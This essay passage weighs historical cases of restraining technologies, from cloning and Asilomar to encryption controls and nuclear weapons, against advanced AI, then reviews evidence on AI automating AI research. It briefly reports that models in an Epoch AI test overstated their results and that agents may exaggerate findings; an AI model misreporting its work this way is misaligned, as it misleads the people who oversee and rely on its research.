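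Human cloning is a weaker example of social restraint than it is often thought to be. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so trying the method on people would probably have meant many failed pregnancies. Most infertile couples also had better options. But the technique improved, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so technical failure now explains less of why people have held back from human cloning than it did in 1997.

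Inherited gene editing makes a change to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on to their children. It could prevent some inherited diseases, although most couples at risk can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one. At an international meeting in Washington in 2015, scientists agreed that it would be irresponsible to try it in a pregnancy before they had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed to it. Congress then barred the US drug regulator from considering applications for such trials.

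In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried, though doctors had simpler ways of protecting them from infection. A third child from the experiment was born the next year. Other scientists condemned the experiment, some called for a worldwide moratorium, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. By 2025 American start-ups were nevertheless raising money for research on editing embryos.

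The norm against gene editing failed to stop one determined scientist, but it did discourage others from following him. That may be enough when each violation affects a few children. Korzekwa warns that AI may leave much less room for failure. Most past technologies became more dangerous as more people used them, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world.

### Recombinant DNA

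In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. The technique promised to transform their field, but some worried that it might also create a new disease. Paul Berg of Stanford University had postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium common in the human gut. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments.

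Scientists largely complied with the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules. They matched the precautions to the estimated danger, from ordinary good practice up to sealed laboratories, and kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. Some work required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and these still had to be developed. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 an American company was selling human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

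The public had a small part in this. When Harvard planned a secure laboratory in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium for several months. A panel of local residents, few with any scientific training, studied the question and let the work proceed with extra safeguards.

Asilomar required little sacrifice from the biologists, who suspended some experiments, in most cases for less than a year, and kept the technology. The pause probably helped them by heading off stricter laws. Most of them also depended on the same few public funders, so a rule attached to grants reached nearly all the relevant researchers. Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can agree to a short delay and use it to learn what precautions they need. It is much weaker evidence that they would give up a technology permanently, or that companies would delay one while spending heavily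 to beat each other to it.

### Counting the technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas casts a wider net. His survey, Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), gives six causes of long delays.

| Cause of delay | Maas's example |
|---|---|
| Nobody saw the opportunity | The flying shuttle, which weavers lacked for five thousand years |
| Inventors misunderstood the law | English mechanical sawmills, which people wrongly thought Parliament had banned |
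| Local taste | Electric cars in the United States, which came to seem less manly than petrol cars |
| Government policy | Firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa |
| Infighting among officials | India's nuclear weapons and early Soviet intercontinental missiles |
| Earlier investment in a rival | Neural networks, while money and hardware went to other kinds of AI |

Maas also lists projects that governments considered or began and then dropped. They include most national nuclear weapons programmes, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

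Not all of these cases show restraint. The weavers went without the flying shuttle because nobody had thought of it. Other cases have a technical explanation. Electric cars in the 1900s had heavy batteries and a short range. They may also have seemed unmanly, but it would take strong evidence to show that taste mattered more. Project Excalibur was an American plan to shoot down missiles with lasers powered by nuclear explosions. Maas attributes its end to worries about risk and to treaty commitments, but its designers had also struggled to show that the laser worked.

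Maas describes a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but many historians reject this story, which the American writer Noel Perrin made popular in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). The government restricted guns but did not abolish them, and both lords and farmers kept theirs. Japan also fought no major war for two centuries after 1638, so its rulers had little reason to pay for better weapons. The case fits Dafoe's account of competition, but it is poor evidence that a government can suppress a weapon its soldiers badly want.

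Maas gives a good reason not to dismiss every doubtful case of restraint. Dangerous weapons that were cancelled are much less well known than those that were built, and some may have left no record. People who do learn of a cancelled project tend to assume that it could never have worked. Restraint therefore looks rarer than it was. Nobody knows whether the missing cases outnumber the ones counted by mistake, so counting examples cannot settle how often restraint succeeds.

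### Whether limits on use would slow AI

Korzekwa argues that limits on the use of a technology also slow its development. When protests and regulations reduced the number of nuclear plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. The plants stayed expensive, which gave power companies another reason not to order any.

Lang's projections give a rough size for this effect. In 2015 a new American plant cost about $3,881 per kilowatt in 2010 prices. If the early learning rate had continued and the world had built the same number of reactors, the figure would have been $349. If construction had also kept accelerating, it would have been $177. On these numbers, building fewer reactors made them about twice as expensive, while the reversal of the learning rate made them eleven times as expensive. Lost practice can stop costs from falling, but it does not explain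 why they rose while companies were still building. Changing rules and badly run construction sites explain that better.

This matters for AI because a limit on release would slow development mainly by depriving companies of practice. A company learns little about building reactors without building one, and the public would know about any reactor it finished. But an AI company can train a model, test it and use it for its own research without selling it to anyone. If regulators forbade the sale, the company would lose revenue and some knowledge of how the model fails in ordinary use. The lost revenue would hurt less than in most industries as long as outside investors fund most of the expansion, though they might leave if they saw no prospect of sales.

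Korzekwa is very uncertain how much such limits would hinder dangerous AI, and notes that the line between testing and deploying a system is unclear. In an intelligence explosion driven by software, the most important use of AI would be inside the laboratory, to build better AI. A government could ban every public release without stopping that feedback loop.

Limits on research would reach it, and both the geoengineering taboo and the pause before Asilomar worked at the research stage. But the taboo governed a small field before many people had built careers in it, and AI is long past that point. Rules for research are also harder to enforce when the work happens on computers. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear power station during construction, but as Korzekwa points out, a data centre that is training a new AI may look much like one that is updating a search engine.

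## Technologies that got past attempts to restrain them

British customs officers in the early nineteenth century searched ships for iron machinery, but it still left the country. Iron machinery is much easier to look for than an AI training run.

### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

Parliament began banning the export of textile machines in the 1690s. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists the later acts, which by the end of the 1780s also covered equipment for metalworking, glass, pottery and paper. Other laws stopped skilled workers from taking their trades abroad. The government wanted to keep the machines from other countries, not to give them up.

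Workers took the knowledge abroad anyway. Samuel Slater, who had memorised the designs of textile machines as an apprentice, moved to the United States at 21 and designed the country's first textile mill. *A History of Western Society* describes William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter who began building cotton-spinning equipment in Belgium in 1799. From the mid-1820s Parliament let skilled workers leave, but it kept the ban on exporting many machines until 1843.

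Britain's ban on exporting machinery hardly worked by the time a minister proposed repealing it in August 1843. In the debate, recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1843), the minister cited a customs official who had called the law ineffective in 1824 and still thought so in 1841. Smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. If officers seized some of the pieces, the owner could buy them back for very little, because nobody else wanted part of a machine, and then export them. The list of banned machines was also out of date and left out valuable new ones.

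In a passage reposted on HackerNoon, the mathematician Charles Babbage cites evidence that insurance on a smuggled shipment of machinery cost 30 to 40 per cent. The minister said that foreign manufacturers who depended on smuggled machines had paid about 50 per cent more for them than British manufacturers paid. Opponents of free export had themselves calculated that machinery made up at most 5 per cent of the value of the goods it produced. On those figures, the ban made foreign cloth about 2.5 per cent more expensive. Once Belgium had its own machine makers, the price difference for machines fell to 20 or 30 per cent, which added at most 1.5 per cent to the price of cloth.

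The ban also encouraged this competition. According to Hansard, Lord Dalhousie told the House of Lords that Belgium was now selling machines to Britain's colonies. Lord Stanhope replied that the government could still enforce the ban if it made manufacturers report who bought their machines. He lost the vote, so his proposal was never tested.

### American controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications.

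In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared on computers abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Supporters also printed PGP's source code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the software.

The Clinton administration tried another approach in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but give government agencies a copy of each key. Companies could choose whether to use it, and very few did. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed how to use the chip's encryption while disabling the government's access. American software firms complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals who didn't face the same export controls. The government took most encryption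 off the munitions list in 1996 and dropped most of the remaining controls in 2000.

The controls failed to stop strong encryption from spreading, but they made ordinary software less secure for more than twenty years. For several years American companies sold foreigners web browsers with deliberately weak encryption, which a French researcher broke in eight days in 1995. Some of that weak code stayed in use long after the law changed, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using it.

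### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons, but gave nobody the right to inspect a suspicious site.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention while expanding its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that employed tens of thousands of people and officially made vaccines and medicines. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik,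 the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The programme stayed hidden because a factory that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines. Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. A government can race against a rival that has already stopped, as the United States had earlier done when it built the atomic bomb in the false belief that Germany was racing to do the same (Dennis, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, 2013).

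Most other members of the treaty apparently complied with it. That is a reasonable record for a rule against stockpiling, but a poor one if a single violator can cause a catastrophe.

### Nuclear weapons as a mixed case

Nobody held back the first nuclear weapon. The United States tested it in 1945, less than seven years after the discovery of fission. The Soviet Union followed in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

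The spread of nuclear weapons then slowed. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2025). There are nine today. Around twenty other governments at least looked into building a bomb and then stopped. Sweden gave up its plans in the 1960s, the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to drop theirs, and Argentina and Brazil backed away from a nuclear rivalry. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

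Many of these countries could have built a bomb if they had persisted. Some relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection, and others feared losing trade or provoking a neighbour. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most governments promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of their civilian reactors. Inspectors had something definite to look for, because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes a large industrial plant. The National Security Archive still considers obtaining these materials the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

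### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Donald MacKenzie and the sociologist Graham Spinardi proposed another barrier in 1995. They argued that building a bomb requires tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pass on through practice and cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. If so, a stolen blueprint is not enough, and the ability to make bombs could even die out. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* contains a longer version of the argument.

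Part of the evidence comes from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physicists knew the nuclear theory well but had underestimated the engineering. For example, they planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another with a gun, then learned in 1944 that plutonium from reactors would react too early and fizzle. So they had to switch to implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium evenly from every side.

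MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer models were approximations, and that designers relied on judgement built up over years of designing and testing. Many designers had a motive to say this because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests. But the minority who supported a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the computer specialists, who had more reason to defend their models.

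Countries that tried to copy the atomic bomb took years, even with a detailed design or people who had worked on the original. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and Soviet spy at Los Alamos, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that would destroy Nagasaki. Soviet scientists set out to reproduce it exactly and needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, and took five years. Its engineers never found a way to stop the blocks of explosive from shrinking unevenly as they set, and filled the gaps with plastic tape. American officials believed that China later gave Pakistan a tested design, but Pakistani engineers still spent several years mastering it.

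Dennis adds a case from within the United States, where the government opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952 and gave its designers access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to bring down the tower holding the device. Inexperience may not be the only reason, because they were trying out unusual designs.

The other delays also had more than one cause. These countries had to produce their own nuclear material as well as design a bomb, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. British officials were also slow to release skilled staff to the project. Tacit knowledge seems to matter less for the step from atomic to hydrogen bombs, since three of the four other countries known to have taken that step did so faster than the United States, which took it first.

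Modern equipment can replace only some of the skills needed to build a nuclear weapon. Iraq spent much of the 1980s buying suitable furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, and its scientists searched the published literature thoroughly, but by 1991 they still had no finished design. The design they were considering was so prone to exploding by accident that an inspector said he would not want to be nearby if it fell off a desk. Iraq lacked skilled people, although Israel had also bombed its main reactor in 1981.

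MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that people could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If every country stopped designing and making them for about two generations, the last people with the skill would die without passing it on. A government that wanted a bomb would then have to invent much of it again, and inspectors might catch it in the attempt. The uninvention would be only partial because everybody would still know that a bomb was possible, which the first designers did not. Engineers could also learn related skills from nuclear power and conventional explosives, and a crude bomb might need much less skill than a modern one. MacKenzie and Spinardi note in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) that South Africa took some shortcuts of this kind.

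### Three physicists and a library

An American experiment thirty years earlier had produced evidence that is awkward for this argument. In 1964 Livermore asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without secret information. A third later joined, and one left. They chose implosion over the easier gun design, partly because it was a more interesting problem. By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a complete design. The laboratory's experts judged that it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

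Livermore's Nth Country Experiment shows that talented newcomers could design a bomb without being taught by anyone who had made one. It is much weaker evidence about manufacturing, because the physicists never built anything. They assumed that their imaginary country already had explosives plants, workshops and a supply of plutonium, which the laboratory estimated would require a $60 million complex and several hundred staff. They could also read twenty years of published research on explosives and reactors that had been unavailable to anyone at Los Alamos, and that made explicit some of what had once been tacit knowledge.

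Livermore's managers evidently believed in tacit knowledge too. They let the physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, in case an expert's facial expression gave something away.

Later work suggests that institutions can repair and reorganise skills that people no longer practise in the old way. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so weapons designers lost the practice on which their judgement depended. Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke studied how the laboratories responded. They found that staff worked hard to keep their knowledge credible, using simulations and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. On this account, uninvention would require closing those institutions, not just waiting. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly describes disarmament as unmaking a whole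 system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs.

All of this evidence best fits Dennis's conclusion that a country without tacit knowledge will fail more often, spend more and take longer, but will probably succeed in the end if it is determined.

### Knowledge in a file

*Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as anything that people can put into words or symbols and copy impersonally, for instance in "computer files". A trained AI model is a computer file made up of billions of numbers, called weights, and whoever copies them gets everything the model can do. Soviet engineers learned what to build from Fuchs's papers, but someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to build anything, though they do need suitable computers and some competent engineers to run the model.

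Biologists have seen a milder version of this change. Dennis describes how a method for copying DNA once worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", until manufacturers built the skill into a machine that anyone could buy.

Making a new model is still closer to making a bomb. The most capable models require enormous numbers of advanced chips and staff who have learned from experience which methods fail at large scale. Someone who stole today's best model would therefore fall behind again when its makers trained the next one. But takeoff theorists worry most about AI that is good at research, and a copy of such a model would include much of the skill needed to produce its successor. The better AI gets at research, the less the need for tacit knowledge would slow new competitors.

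Uninvention is unlikely for models that companies have already published, since copies exist on computers all over the world. Chips, by contrast, wear out or become outdated, and very few companies can make the best ones. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post, compares American limits on chip exports with Britain's old ban on exporting machinery. A good carpenter could build a spinning machine, whereas equipment for making chips contains thousands of parts, many of which only specialists in other countries can make. American officials can also punish foreign companies in ways that British customs officers could not, but smugglers have still taken restricted chips into China. Rules that make chip sellers check their customers resemble what Lord Stanhope wanted for looms.

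### Whether overwhelming advantages always win

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of the start-up Mechanize, argues that people can hold back a technology only if something else does nearly the same job. On this account, countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but states built nuclear weapons because nothing could replace them. Human cloning is not a counterexample, the founders say, because it would take decades to give anybody an advantage. When a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", they expect that efforts to prevent it will fail, though they accept that governments may be able to delay it or regulate its use.

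Their other examples are the printing press, the British machinery ban and American encryption controls. In all three, people tried to keep a technology from others or to control what others did with it. None shows a society trying and failing to give up an overwhelming advantage of its own. Barnett and colleagues also exaggerate the encryption case. They write that the government prosecuted developers and promoted mandatory access to messages, but Zimmermann never faced charges and nobody had to use the Clipper chip.

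Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replied to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*, written for the Cosmos Institute. He objects that nobody could prove Mechanize wrong, because if people hold back a technology, Mechanize's founders can say that its advantage was not decisive after all. He also points out that the founders started with a claim about technology in general and then narrowed it to decisive technologies. Mechanize is also hiring, so it benefits if engineers think the outcome is settled.

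A fairer test would use judgements that people made before the outcome was known. In 1963 nuclear weapons looked so valuable that Kennedy feared up to twenty countries would soon have them, and most of those countries never acquired any. Barnett and colleagues could correctly answer that every great power built nuclear weapons, but this reduces their claim to a prediction that somebody will develop a decisive technology. That prediction leaves open when this will happen, how many others will follow and what rules they will accept.

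Drago's main positive example is renewable energy. Solar and wind power were once too expensive to compete with coal, and governments paid to develop them until they could. He wants people to do the same for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. The example supports his view that people can steer technology, but it also fits Mechanize's theory, since the subsidies worked by creating a substitute. The subsidies also took decades, a problem Drago recognises. He thinks AI that assists people must become widely used before too many of them lose their jobs and their power as consumers.

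He also cites the Aztecs, who put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, even though people could have pushed carts by hand. This is good evidence that societies don't always adopt an efficient solution, but weaker evidence about AI, because no neighbour with wagons threatened to conquer the Aztecs until the Spanish arrived.

### What separates the cases

The table compares three technologies that people mostly held back, one mixed case, and three that people failed to restrain. Seven cases are too few to estimate the odds of restraining AI, especially when their outcomes are already known, but they show which features tended to occur together.

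| Case | Who gains, and how soon | Substitutes | Visible facilities | Ease of copying | Able to do it | Could one failure cause disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (held in some countries) | Power companies, after years | Coal, gas, renewables | Yes | Low | Dozens of countries | Regional |
| Solar geoengineering (held so far) | The whole world, over years | Cutting emissions, more slowly | Flights, yes | Moderate | Several countries | Possibly |
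| Human cloning (held) | A few families, after years | Fertility treatment | No | Low; needs skill | Many laboratories | No |
| Nuclear weapons (mixed) | The state that owns them, at once | None | Mostly | Designs high, materials low | Dozens; nine have them | Yes |
| Textile machinery (escaped) | Foreign mill owners, within a few years | Worse machines | Factories yes, cargo no | High for skilled workers | Thousands of people | No |
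| Encryption (escaped) | Every user, at once | Foreign software | No | Almost free | Millions of people | No |
| Soviet biological weapons (escaped) | The army, after years | Nuclear weapons | Looked like vaccine plants | Germs high, skill low | Several countries | Possibly |
| **Advanced AI** | Developers and their governments, within months | Weaker AI and human workers, for some uses | Data centres yes, their purpose no | Models almost free, new ones hard | A few companies at the frontier | Possibly |

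AI resembles nuclear weapons and encryption in that those who adopt it gain directly. A company that uses a better model can profit from it the same month, whereas no single country could collect most of the benefit of geoengineering. Whether AI has a good substitute depends on the use. A hospital can keep its human receptionists, but a laboratory has no comparable alternative once a rival has automated its research.

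AI development is only partly visible from outside. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city and is hard to hide, but its purpose is as hard to see from outside as the contents of the tanks at Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme. Inspectors would need access to the building or to records from the chips. Training a model is hard to replicate, as building nuclear weapons is, but a trained model can be copied easily, like encryption software. Controls on chips and large training runs therefore look more promising than attempts to recall a model once copies have spread.

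The small number of companies at the frontier is the most encouraging entry, but also the one most likely to get worse, because cheaper chips and better algorithms each year let more people train a given model.

The last column affects what counts as success. Limiting nuclear weapons to nine countries was a considerable achievement, because each country that stayed out reduced the risk. If AI is similar, even slow and incomplete controls are worth having. If a single system could endanger everyone, as Korzekwa fears, a treaty that nearly everyone obeyed could still fail as the Biological Weapons Convention did, because one member secretly continued its work.

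## Tests of whether AI can do AI research

Governments trying to agree on controls would have little time if AI were already doing most of the research that improves it. Evaluators test whether AI can do this research by giving parts of it to AI agents, which are models that can run programs and work through long tasks alone. Some laboratories have also published records of how much AI helps their staff. AI is very good at research tasks whose results a computer can check, but much less reliable at coming up with an important idea or recognising a good result. Even so, it may already have helped to double the pace of progress at one leading company.

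### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, publishes the best-known measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, counted in hours of a skilled person's work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as:

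$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $k$ measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the model succeeds half the time. For the model to succeed more reliably, tasks must be much shorter. If $h$ is 16 hours and $k$ is 0.8, for example, the model reaches 80 per cent success only on tasks that take a person less than three hours.

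A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. It doesn't mean that an agent could replace an employee for two days, because the people METR timed were new to each task, like freelancers, and the tasks were self-contained with a clear test of success. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third and never solved another third.

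METR confirmed in January 2026 that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year at the old rate and tenfold at the new one. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours. METR had to write harder tasks to measure this, because its earlier ones were not reliable above 16 hours.

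Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more trustworthy than any single figure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician William Fithian (2026), covers 26 models and 228 tasks. It finds that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold rises. Leading models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this easy stretch can't explain the rapid growth since then. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong by ErnestScribbler (2026), allows for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would make the horizons too high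 or too low by a factor of 2.3.

The more serious doubt is that the tests tend to measure AI on the kinds of tasks where companies have found it easiest to improve. AI learns fastest when a computer can check its answers, and evaluators prefer the same kinds of tasks because they are easy to score.

METR tried to correct for this in November by adding tasks that require judgement. For example, it asked models to design new tests of AI. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Models already usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

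### Inventing a method and recognising a good result

AI agents have already done some useful research of their own. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, describe agents that worked as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

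Epoch AI set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

Both problems had measurable answers, but the results differed partly because the agents at Anthropic competed with the ideas of a group of good researchers, whereas Epoch AI's models had to match a method that had already proved successful. Many people try to improve the training of AI, and only a small share of their ideas work. An agent could be better than most researchers on an ordinary day and still not produce the occasional idea that moves the field forward. Testing ideas on small models is also much cheaper, so an agent can fail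 many times and try again.

Tests of invention do not stay valid for long, because once researchers publish an idea, it can enter the next model's training data. Evaluators then cannot tell whether that model could have invented the idea. Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's task without fully solving it, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

Unpublished research avoids this problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from human researchers' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A related essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argues that evaluators have relied too heavily on narrow tasks with verifiable answers, and that this led some people to think automated AI research was close.

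Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail, and the judges may have preferred their own approach to somebody else's. They were still better placed than most people to notice a result that looked finished but did not answer the question. A laboratory that runs thousands of agents needs somebody to catch such results, especially if agents exaggerate their findings. Otherwise it could produce far more papers without making much more progress.

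### Feeling faster and being faster

Researchers' own impressions are poor evidence of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to save them about 24 per cent of their time and afterwards thought it had saved 20 per cent, but tasks with AI took 19 per cent longer.

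The models in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown provides little evidence about current AI. A follow-up described in METR's February 2026 progress report suggested a speed-up, but METR could not measure it well because many programmers no longer wanted to do part of their work without AI. The programmers who declined to take part, and the tasks that participants withheld, were probably the ones where AI helped most. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it for comparison.

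The gap between perceived and measured benefits still matters because laboratories often ask their staff how much AI helps. Anthropic used such a survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May 2026 and agreed with the conclusion, but thought the survey provided little evidence for it because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research considerably before automating all of it.

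Time saved can also be a misleading measure of what people gain. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in minutes. Building it by hand could have taken days, but without AI the researcher might never have thought it worth building. In another 2026 survey, METR asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked.

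### What the laboratories have recorded

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but says overall progress probably won't rise as fast as either. The company hopes to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

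OpenAI updated this record in November. Its agents now finish 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. The OpenAI researchers who use agents most spend up to $23,000 a day on computing for them.

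Those success rates are much lower than one would expect from the time horizons on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's measurements. For the same models, the METR-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam thinks that forecasters have mistaken performance on tidy test problems for performance at work, and that the gap between the two is growing.

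The comparison is rougher than these ratios suggest, partly because Naam estimated the models' METR horizons from their scores on a general index of AI ability. Some tasks inside a company may also be impossible, as Naam discusses, whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks. But nobody screens real research questions to make sure they have answers, so this is also a reason to expect AI to find research harder than a test. A large gap would remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong.

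Google DeepMind found even less sign of acceleration. AI wrote most of its production code, but the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

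The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports, however, that a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI's contribution grew quickly that autumn, or if AI helped staff release models sooner without making each one better than the trend predicted. Without newer measurements, the October figures deserve more weight than a remark in an interview.

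A laboratory's internal record covers real research, including the meetings and failed experiments that a test leaves out. Its main weakness is that it combines the effects of many changes. A laboratory that uses more AI is usually also buying chips, hiring people and reorganising its teams, so if its models improve faster, somebody has to work out how much each change contributed.

### An outside look at Anthropic

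METR tried to measure how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal test scores, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old rate.

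*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

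This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can accelerate AI research, but the estimate varies with the method. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make its later progress look too fast, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests. The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, so it could miss a weakness in judgement.

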